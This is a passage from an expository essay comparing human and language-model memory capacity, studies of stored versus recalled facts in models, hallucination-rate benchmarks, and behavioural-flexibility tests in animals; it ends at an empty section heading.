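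Landauer analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which participants read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would raise the score. In many of the experiments, people who had never seen the material took the same test, so that he could estimate how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed. He divided the information remembered by the time spent studying and got nearly two bits per second for every kind of material.

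A person who stored two bits per second throughout a 16-hour waking day would store about 115,000 bits a day, or 2.9 billion over 70 years. Merkle estimates the lifetime total at somewhat over a billion bits and says this figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) report in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that Landauer arrived at about a billion bits by several methods.

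One of those routes used memory for pictures. Landauer supposed that the brain stores a random code for each picture. If the codes were very short, a new picture would often have the same code as an old one, and people would wrongly think they had seen it before. From people's actual accuracy, he estimated that each code must be 10 to 14 bits long. Mollica and Piantadosi note that more recent experiments on adults and on children aged four and six gave results in the same range.

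People can recognize a huge number of pictures after seeing each one once. Standing, in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, concluded that this capacity is "almost limitless" under the right conditions. The finding is consistent with a modest total in bits, because a person who only has to say which of two pictures is familiar needs very little information about each. At 14 bits each, 10,000 pictures take up 140,000 bits, or 17.5 kilobytes.

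In 2006, Joël Fagot and Robert Cook tested the same ability in two pigeons and two baboons, which had to learn which of two responses went with each picture. The pigeons reached their limit at 800 to 1,200 pictures. The baboons learned 3,500 to 5,000 and were still learning after more than three years. Choosing correctly between two responses demonstrates one bit per picture, so the better baboon's answers amount to about 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. Estimates from behaviour are lower bounds, and sometimes very low ones. This one leaves out the information the baboon must have stored to tell the pictures apart, and the many things it knew that the test did not cover.

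Landauer's estimate is open to the same objection. He did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, or the size of working memory. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), a response in the journal *Cognitive Science*, challenged his figures as estimates of human capacity. Landauer replied that year that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacities. This seems a fair defence, but it means the billion bits are little guide to how much more a person could have learned with more time or better material.

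Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess was that an adult's knowledge of English takes up 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings account for 12 million of those bits. This figure assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, and treats each meaning as a region in an abstract space with 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, word frequencies 80,000, and grammar about 700. Different assumptions about meaning produced totals from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Even the highest is only about 4% of Landauer's total of a billion bits.

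### The dispute over ten bits per second

A newer estimate concerns how fast people take in and act on information. The New York Times (2024) reported that researchers writing in *Neuron* put the flow of information in the human brain at ten bits per second. Streaming a high-definition video takes about five million bits per second.

Typing shows why the estimate is so low. An advanced typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. Readers can often guess the next letter of English text, so each keystroke carries only about one bit on average, compared with five or more if dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about ten bits a second. Contests in memorizing playing cards give a similar result. A shuffled pack can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so its order contains about 226 bits. The world record holder in 2018 studied a pack for 12.74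 seconds before recalling it, a rate of about 18 bits a second.

Critics object that the estimate covers only deliberate behaviour, and that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals the nervous system uses to keep a person upright or correct a stumble. The objection is reasonable, but it matters more for storing physical skills than for storing facts, which people learn mainly by reading, listening and looking. Someone who took in ten bits per second for 16 hours a day over 80 years and forgot nothing would store about 17 billion bits, or 2.1 gigabytes. Landauer's two bits per second measures what people still remember minutes or days later, so it makes sense that his rate is lower.

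### Bits per parameter

Counting the bits of knowledge a language model has acquired from ordinary text is difficult because nobody knows how many the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A computer program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random from fixed lists, then wrote them up in English sentences. The employer determined the city where the person worked.

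Choosing values at random from a list makes their information easy to calculate. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contains about 16 bits. The birth city (one of 200) contains 7.6 bits, the university (one of 300) 8.2, the subject (one of 100) 6.6 and the employer (one of 263) 8.0. The working city adds nothing because the employer determines it. With the pronoun and name included, the total is a little over 50 bits per person.

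Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of different sizes on biographies of up to 20 million such people. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to reproduce the biographies as accurately as it did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could learn a little under four million of these biographies. The models could also answer questions, such as when a particular person was born, rather than only repeat whole biographies.

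The models reached this rate only when they encountered each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 encounters, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was irrelevant "junk" and each useful fact still appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The name of a reliable website at the top of a page might similarly help a model distinguish good sources from bad.

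Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. A random string has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. They measured how much a trained model shortened the description of its training data. If a string contains 400 bits, and someone who has the model needs only 100 more bits to specify it exactly, the model holds 300 bits about that string. As they gave a model more strings, the total it memorized rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as its capacity. Capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the style of OpenAI's GPT series.

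Doubling each parameter from 16 to 32 binary digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the space in a parameter therefore doesn't store retrievable data. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that their models lost no knowledge when each parameter was rounded to 8 binary digits, though rounding to 4 reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Morris and colleagues, who estimated 3.6, counted any information that made the data easier to predict, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts about named people, which a model has to link to the right name. The models in both studies were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the largest that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. Applying either rate to a model with a trillion parameters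 assumes that the rate still holds for models several hundred times larger than those tested.

With ordinary text, a model can also save space by learning general rules. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized their training text until they were full, then began replacing details of individual passages with patterns shared by many. One model they mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold only 3.6 gigabytes, so it must have discarded most of the detail.

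### Factual recall in real models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models that people actually use. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model cannot work out by reasoning. Some ask what year a particular museum or university was founded. Others ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. The questions cover seven levels of obscurity, with 200 at each level. Li assigned most questions to a level by checking which of six reference models could answer them. An automated check later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

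Li calibrated the test on 93 models whose parameter counts are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Every tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li used this relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90% range for that estimate is 1.5 to 15 trillion, which is probably too narrow because very few of the calibration models had a trillion parameters or more.

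Li also asked whether developers have learned to fit more facts into the same number of parameters. Some researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", which says that a model's capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to facts, the scores of models of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

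Among models of a given size, scores on reasoning tests improved much faster than scores on factual recall. Models gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, which mixes knowledge and reasoning. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they gained only 0.03, though Li had data on just ten models for that comparison. Li's explanation is that better training can give a model a more compact way to do arithmetic or follow an argument, but the model has to store a museum's founding year because no method can derive it from other facts.

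This is strong evidence that factual recall has not followed the Densing Law, but weaker evidence that there has been no progress at all, because the confidence interval extends to 0.33 points a month. That is about four points a year, which is what a model would gain from about 1.8 times as many parameters.

The test also measures what models answer, which may be less than what they store. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and some developers train their models to refuse when unsure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. At the fifth level, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Li thinks the lower score is more likely due to a change in refusals than a loss of knowledge. An earlier version of the test deducted points for wrong answers. An outside check found that the program did not score answers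 as Li had described and that the size estimates for leading models depended heavily on the deduction. Li removed the deduction and rescored every model.

Language models mostly store facts that their training text repeats. The average model recognized computer scientists with more than 10,000 citations 59% of the time, against 7% for those with fewer than 100. For well-known institutions and places, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. Few of the many texts that mention a famous bridge say when it opened. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that each separate fact must appear many times in training for a model to store it.

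### Comparing the totals

These rates make it possible to calculate Hinton's comparison. A byte is eight bits, a gigabyte is a billion bytes, and a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes.

| What the figure describes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a human brain's synapses, using the rat figure from Samavat and colleagues | 100 trillion synapses × 4.1 to 4.59 bits | 51 to 57 terabytes |
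| Capacity of a large language model, using the rates from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues | 1 trillion parameters × 2 to 3.6 bits | 250 to 450 gigabytes |
| What a person remembers, using Landauer's estimate | About 1 billion bits | 125 megabytes |

On these figures, the brain has more than 100 times the model's storage, but the model can hold at least 2,000 times as much as a person has been shown to remember. Both halves of Hinton's claim look roughly right. Even if Landauer's estimate were ten times too low, the model could still hold at least 200 times as much as a person remembers.

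The brain's lead in hardware is less certain than the table suggests. The rat figure comes from a tiny block of tissue in one region of the hippocampus, but most synapses in a human brain are in other regions. Figures for other regions and species are mostly lower, and the binary synapses of the mouse visual cortex might store only one bit each. The number of human synapses is also uncertain, and Merkle cites estimates from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the lowest of these estimates and 2 bits per synapse, the brain's capacity would be 2.5 terabytes. A model with five trillion parameters, roughly Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, could hold 2.25 terabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. Under these assumptions, the brain would have only slightly more capacity than the model, and at one bit per synapse it would have less.

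The totals also measure different things. The figure for synapses is based on the number of distinct sizes a synapse can take, whether or not they store anything useful. The closest equivalent in a model is the number of bits used to store each parameter, often 16, which would give a trillion-parameter model 2 terabytes. The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are what models retained after training designed to fill them. Nobody has filled a brain this way, so there is no comparable figure for people. Landauer's total is what people remembered from ordinary study, and it includes pictures and music as well as facts.

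A closer match to Landauer's figure would count only the facts that researchers have extracted from a model. Hu and colleagues extracted 38.4 million statements from one. If each contains 7 to 16 bits, like the items in the invented biographies, they total about 270 to 610 million bits, less than Landauer's billion. The list is incomplete, so the model certainly holds more. Still, the comparison suggests that the model exceeds people in the number of facts it can put into words, since no person could come close to 38 million, but not necessarily in the total information remembered.

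Hinton's further suggestion, that models may have the better learning algorithm, doesn't follow from any of these numbers, because models get far more to learn from. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 1,600 times the 7 billion or so words someone would read in 80 years at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 encounters with a fact to reach their full capacity, while Standing's participants recognized pictures they had seen once. Recognizing a picture is easier than recalling a birth date, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that models learn more from each encounter. Hinton's point that copies of a model can share what they learn also concerns how much experience a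 model has available, not how efficiently it learns.

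## Experiments on reaching stored facts

An ordinary test marks a language model's answer as wrong whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it. To distinguish these cases, Calderon and colleagues at Google Research built a test called WikiProfile. They check whether a model can supply a fact when shown the passage where the fact originally appeared, and then whether it can answer questions about the fact without that passage.

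### How the test works

WikiProfile covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers very likely use to train their models. An automated process based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts that are hard to guess, wrote ten questions about each, and used web searches to discard questions with more than one correct answer. The researchers then inspected 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as faulty.

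One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that formed in 1985. According to Wikipedia, its founders were three former members of another band, Friends Again, and the bassist Bobby Paterson. A model has ten tasks for this fact:

- It continues the Wikipedia text, which stops just before Paterson's name. The text gives the band's home city and the names of the other three founders.
- It reads the same text with a question about the bassist's name in place of the last sentence.
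- It answers two direct questions, without the text, about which bassist formed Love and Money with the former members of Friends Again. One question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds more like everyday speech.
- It answers two reverse questions about which band Paterson formed with them, again in two wordings.
- It answers the same four questions in multiple-choice form, with four options each.

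Each model does every task eight times, because its answers can vary. Another model marks the answers. Refusals and vague answers don't count either way, and the tested model passes a task if more than half of its remaining answers are right. Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that include the Wikipedia text. They call it "known" if the model passes all four open questions without the text. The multiple-choice questions don't affect either label.

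Suppose a model names Paterson in six of its eight attempts to continue the text, so the fact counts as encoded. The model also passes both direct questions and one reverse question, but names the wrong band in five of its eight answers to the other reverse question. It therefore does not count as knowing the fact, even though most of its answers were right.

The researchers then repeat the four open questions with "thinking" switched on, so the model generates intermediate text before it answers. If it now passes all four, they class the fact as recallable only with thinking. Otherwise, they class it as a recall failure. They never allow thinking in the tasks that test encoding, because the model might work out an answer that it had not stored.

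### What the models stored and what they recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. The last column below shows the share of a model's encoded facts that it recalled without thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 74% |
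| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 86.1% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.6% | 79.6% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.1% | 64.8% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.8% | 67.3% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 41.5% | 57.3% | 49% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 47% |
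| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6% |

The strongest models in the study, which developers have since replaced, had stored nearly every fact in the test. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 could not recall 34%. Thinking reduced these figures to 11% and 12%. Across the models trained to use thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they had not recalled directly.

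The definitions account for part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but counts as known only if it passes all four of another set. If results were independent, a model with the same 90% chance of passing every task, with or without the Wikipedia text, would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66% of them. In practice, results on the same fact tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller.

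Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for 65% of the facts it had encoded, and both direct questions for 83%. About half of the failures therefore come from also requiring it to answer in reverse. For the other 17% of encoded facts, it failed at least one direct question even though it had produced the same answer when it saw the Wikipedia text. This is good evidence that recall can fail for a stored fact, but someone who asks only direct questions would run into the problem much less often than the headline figures suggest.

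The encoding result seems fairly solid. The best models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers required the models to be right more than 99% of the time. Another grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the original one on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

It is less certain why thinking helps. Models trained to use thinking became more consistent as well as more accurate, so for them the main reason can't be that thinking makes answers more varied and one of the eight more likely to be right. By contrast, the larger Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, gave at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often.

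A model might also infer the answer from other facts. If it has stored that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, it could guess where Oasis first performed. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mostly helps a model find the stored fact itself, partly because thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. This is plausible, though a model that has stored a fact about Oasis has probably also stored related facts that would help it infer the answer.

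### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They tested this with invented celebrities, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which Berglund's team paired at random. For some celebrities, the training sentences always put the name first, as in a statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For others, they always put the description first. The team could then ask for each fact in the reverse order.

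*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to how models are trained. A model learns to predict what comes next, so a sentence that mentions the band Love and Money before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, trains the model to produce his name after the band's, but does not directly train it to do the reverse.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, but kept names intact, so that "Bobby Paterson" would not become "Paterson Bobby". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

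On WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models found reverse questions harder than direct ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking, the difference shrank from about nine points to two. But in the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models found them easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always recall it in reverse.

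Multiple choice may not be able to show that. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model can check whether Paterson fits by using what it learned in the forward direction, from the band to its bassist, without a separate path from the bassist to the band. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out, such as Friends Again in this example, which the question has already identified as a different band.

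The two experiments also concern different kinds of fact. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of the name and description in their training statements about each invented celebrity, whereas a Wikipedia fact may appear on the web in both orders. A model that answers a reverse question about a real band may therefore have learned that direction separately. WikiProfile shows that a model that can't answer a reverse question often still has enough stored information to recognize the answer, but this doesn't overturn the earlier finding about what a model learns from statements in one direction.

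### Recall and recognition in people

People can also recognize answers they cannot recall. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not answer one, he asked whether they thought they would recognize the answer. On a later multiple-choice test, they did better on the questions whose answers they had expected to recognize. Psychologists call this expectation a feeling of knowing.

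A year later, Roger Brown and David McNeill studied the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone feels sure they know a word but cannot recall it. They read definitions of uncommon words to students and questioned those who got stuck. The students could often give the missing word's first letter or number of syllables, so they had retrieved part of what they had stored. People often recall the word by thinking about related things or where they came across it. Calderon and colleagues compare this with the way thinking helps a model.

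Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment is a closer match to WikiProfile. Their students recalled many more words when they could see the category names. The Wikipedia text before a missing name provides the same sort of help but is much longer, with at least 100 words in half of the passages, while the students had only a category name for each word. In both experiments, extra information that did not contain the answer allowed people or models to produce answers they had failed to produce without it.

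The comparison with the tip-of-the-tongue state is looser. That state is defined by the person's sense of knowing the word, and WikiProfile does not measure anything similar. The researchers told the models to give short answers and marked them right or wrong. When a model failed, they did not ask whether it would recognize the answer and then check whether it could, as Hart did with people. A person's failure is also usually temporary, and the word may come back an hour later without help. A model's parameters stay the same between attempts, so if it fails to recall a fact in most of its eight answers today, it will presumably fail in about the same proportion tomorrow.

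Calderon and colleagues did not test people, so the percentages in the table have no human equivalent. Most people would fail the question about Love and Money because they have never heard of the band. To compare recall fairly, researchers would first have to teach people a set of facts, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with their word lists. The parallel is therefore loose, and Calderon and colleagues do not claim that models retrieve facts the way people do.

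### Rare facts and the size of a model

On Li's test of obscure facts, scores keep rising with the number of parameters. This suggests that larger models can still store more, even if the best models have already stored 95 to 98% of the facts.

The two results are compatible because they concern different facts. The best models have nearly reached the limit of WikiProfile, but every fact in it comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and even an unpopular page is prominent compared with most of the web. Li tested much more obscure subjects, down to computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify them. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

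WikiProfile shows a strong effect of size among smaller models. In the Gemma family, the share of facts encoded rose from 14% at 1 billion parameters to 76% at 27 billion. The figures suggest that recall improved too, since the smallest Gemma model recalled 6% of its encoded facts without thinking and the largest recalled 47%. Calderon and colleagues say that larger size increases what these models store without necessarily improving recall, because recall failures make up a growing share of the results. But those failures became more common mainly because the larger models had stored many more facts that they could fail to recall.

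A fact's popularity affects recall more than storage in the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but 63.3% of the unpopular ones. Thinking raised recall by 11 percentage points for popular facts and 20 for unpopular ones.

Some of the wrong answers on Li's test may therefore concern facts that the models had stored. Li asked each question without a passage from the original source, so the scores reflect both storage and recall. A model's size probably affects both. Separating the two effects would require a test like WikiProfile but with much more obscure facts.

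### Knowing what one does not know

A person who cannot remember a name will often say so, but a language model may give a wrong name in the same confident tone it uses for a right one. Developers call such invented answers hallucinations.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measured how often models do this. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search engine or other tools. The instructions told them to answer only if they were confident, and that not answering was better than being wrong.

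One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 counts as wrong, and a statement that the model isn't sure counts as not attempted. The researchers then calculate

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

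The rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. A rate of 60% means that when the model failed to give the full correct answer, it gave a wrong one 60% of the time, not that 60% of all its answers were wrong. The researchers also report a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced this test with a 3,000-question version, for which it had removed questions that were too easy or publicly available, added new ones and corrected others (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% on this version, compared with 4% for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2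 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

These large differences don't follow how much knowledge the models store. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of only 8%.

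A model with a low hallucination rate can still give many wrong answers. On the original test, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. That is nearly twice the share for Claude Fable 5.2, even though the newer model faced a harder set of questions. Someone who wants as few wrong answers as possible therefore needs to consider both a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate.

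A low hallucination rate also does not prove that a model can identify the questions it would answer correctly. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. A drop in the rate is more informative when the number of correct answers does not drop too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. The newer model was evidently better at declining questions it would have got wrong.

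This ability also affects how much of its stored information a model can access. The leading models could recall 10 to 20% of the facts in WikiProfile only with thinking, which takes extra computing. Calderon and colleagues point out that to use thinking efficiently, a model has to recognize when its immediate answer is not good enough. It also has to recognize this to decide when to look something up.

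### Search engines and libraries

A cue helps a model reach a fact it has stored, while a search engine can also supply facts it never stored. WikiProfile's automatic process checked every open question with Google Search before accepting it, so a model with the same search tool could presumably answer nearly all of them. The gap between encoded and known facts would then matter much less, whether or not the search engine is counted as part of the system.

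Search should help most with rare facts. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models that relied on memory were unreliable on less popular facts. Retrieval, in which a program fetches relevant text for the model, succeeded on those facts. This result is expected if the main problem is access to the fact, whether the model failed to store it or failed to recall it.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models did substantially better on the benchmark's search tasks than on tasks they had to answer from memory, and concludes that models with web access are more trustworthy. Search plausibly helps, but it is hard to tell how much, because the two sets of tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Giving the same model the same questions with and without search would measure the effect better.

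People with access to the web don't automatically match people who already know a subject. GPQA is a set of science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching. Artificial Analysis cites scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from outside the field who could use the web. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. The questions require reasoning as well as facts, so the result is weak evidence about looking up a single fact, such as a bassist's name. But it does show that people can have access to relevant information without being able to use it.

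Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge matters for models in the same way. A model has to understand the context of a question, and any acronyms in it, before it can choose good search terms. They also say that models sometimes search when they don't need to and fail to search when they should. A model that knows fairly little but rarely guesses may therefore work well with a search engine, because it can look up what it doesn't know. They suggest this use for models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, but their test allowed no tools, so they could not measure how well it works.

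## Animal laboratory tasks given to AI systems

A system that can recall a fact, or look it up, may still fail to change its behaviour when the rules change. Biologists have tested animals' ability to make such changes for over a century, and some researchers now give AI systems versions of the same tasks. In a rough comparison on one set of nine tasks, the best language models do about as well as laboratory rodents. But the result can depend heavily on how the experimenter presents a task, as psychologists had already found with animals.

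### How biologists measure flexibility

One popular test is reversal learning. An experimenter rewards an animal for choosing a black door over a white one until it does so reliably, then moves the reward to the white door and counts how many tries the animal needs to switch. Some experimenters keep moving the reward back and forth to see whether the animal gets faster at switching.

A set-shifting test changes which feature matters, so an animal or person who has learned to choose by colour must start choosing by shape. In a detour task, food sits behind a barrier, and the animal must move away from the food to reach it. Mazes test memory for places and the ability to choose a route.

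Other researchers use puzzle boxes. Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility*, describe a transparent box for squirrels with levers running through it, some of which hold a nut. A squirrel can free a nut by pushing the end of the lever nearest the nut or by pulling the far end. Pulling the near end would bring the nut towards the squirrel, but the nut's container blocks the lever.

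Biologists disagree about what these tests measure. Lea and colleagues found that some use "behavioural flexibility" for almost any learned adjustment to local conditions, while others mean only reversal learning or skill with puzzle boxes. Animals that do well on one test also don't always do well on another. Among common mynas in Australia, birds that were good at solving new problems were not necessarily good at reversal. Rats raised alone can solve a problem normally but have trouble learning its reversal.

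Flexibility is not always an advantage. Researchers watched 28 oystercatchers opening mussels, and 27 of them used only one technique. Pheasant chicks that were quicker at reversal learning were less likely to survive as adults.

Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, call a behaviour flexible if experience can change the rules that govern it throughout an animal's life. A male fruit fly that begins a fixed courtship routine when it smells a receptive female is responding to its environment, but its behaviour is not flexible because the rule stays the same. Mikhalevich and colleagues also warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, so an animal that behaves flexibly is not necessarily planning or reasoning.

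### A model that separates knowledge from behaviour

Lea and colleagues tried to define the term more precisely with a simple model. Each response an animal could make has a strength, which represents what the animal has learned about it. A reward multiplies the strength of the response the animal has just made by 1 + *a*, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − *b*. The model then rescales all the strengths so they add up to 1.

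What the animal actually does depends on the probability of each response, which can differ from its strength. The rule is equivalent to

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + u)

where s is the strength of a response, p is its probability before a final rescaling, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under a bell curve up to a given point), and u represents flexibility. If u is zero, strength and probability are equal. If u is negative, the strongest response dominates behaviour more than its strength would suggest. For example, suppose one response has a strength of 0.64 and nine others have 0.04 each. With u at −1, the animal makes the strongest response about 90% of the time.

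In one set of simulations, only one of ten responses earned a reward. Once the simulated animal had made that response in nine out of ten tries, the reward moved to another response.

| Value of u | Tries needed to learn the first response | Strength of that response once learned | Tries needed after the reward moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66 | 0.64 | 86 |
| 0 | 95 | 0.82 | 130 |
| +1 | 167 | 0.98 | 193 |

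When u was −1, the simulated animal met the target while its other responses still had some strength, so it had less to unlearn when the reward moved. Lea and colleagues suggest that an animal's flexibility may come from knowledge it has but is not currently showing in its behaviour. On this view, a large store of knowledge helps an animal adapt, whereas Chollet's formula counts relevant prior knowledge against a system.

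The model does not explain everything biologists call flexibility. Changing u speeds up or slows down initial learning and reversal together, so the model can't explain why some rats learn normally but reverse poorly. Lea and colleagues acknowledge this and don't assume that the formula describes anything physical in a brain.

### Macphail's hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. Most published responses were critical, because some species do better than others on many tests. Macphail answered that a species may fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

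He was building on M. E. Bitterman's 1965 argument about fish that had not improved over repeated reversals. The fish might have lacked the ability, but they might also have been less hungry than other animals, found the reward less attractive, or had trouble seeing the choices or making the required movement. Bitterman called such conditions contextual variables.

In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and then must choose which of two other pictures matches it. Monkeys that learn this with a few pictures can usually do it with new ones, which suggests that they have learned a general rule about sameness. Pigeons in early experiments mostly failed when the pictures were new.

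Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, review later experiments in which researchers made pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared and trained them with three pictures instead of two. The pecking encouraged the pigeons to treat the sample as separate from the choices. Two pictures produce only four arrangements of sample and choices, and a pigeon can memorize the right response to each. Three pictures produce 12, which makes memorizing harder and the general rule more useful. With both changes, the pigeons did as well as monkeys on new pictures.

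Macphail acknowledged that nobody can list every contextual variable, so nobody can rule them all out. His hypothesis is therefore very hard to refute, because a supporter can always blame a condition that no one has adjusted yet. Colombo and Scarf take a more moderate position. They think the species they reviewed differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions before an ability appears, but not in kind. The monkeys needed only one response to the sample and two training pictures, which seems to be a real difference from pigeons.

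The same uncertainty affects comparisons between species with very different bodies and habits. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, recommend choosing tasks that suit each animal's way of life. For example, ferrets don't use their paws to handle objects in complex ways, so a tool-use task may measure their dexterity more than their reasoning.

### Nine rodent tasks for language models

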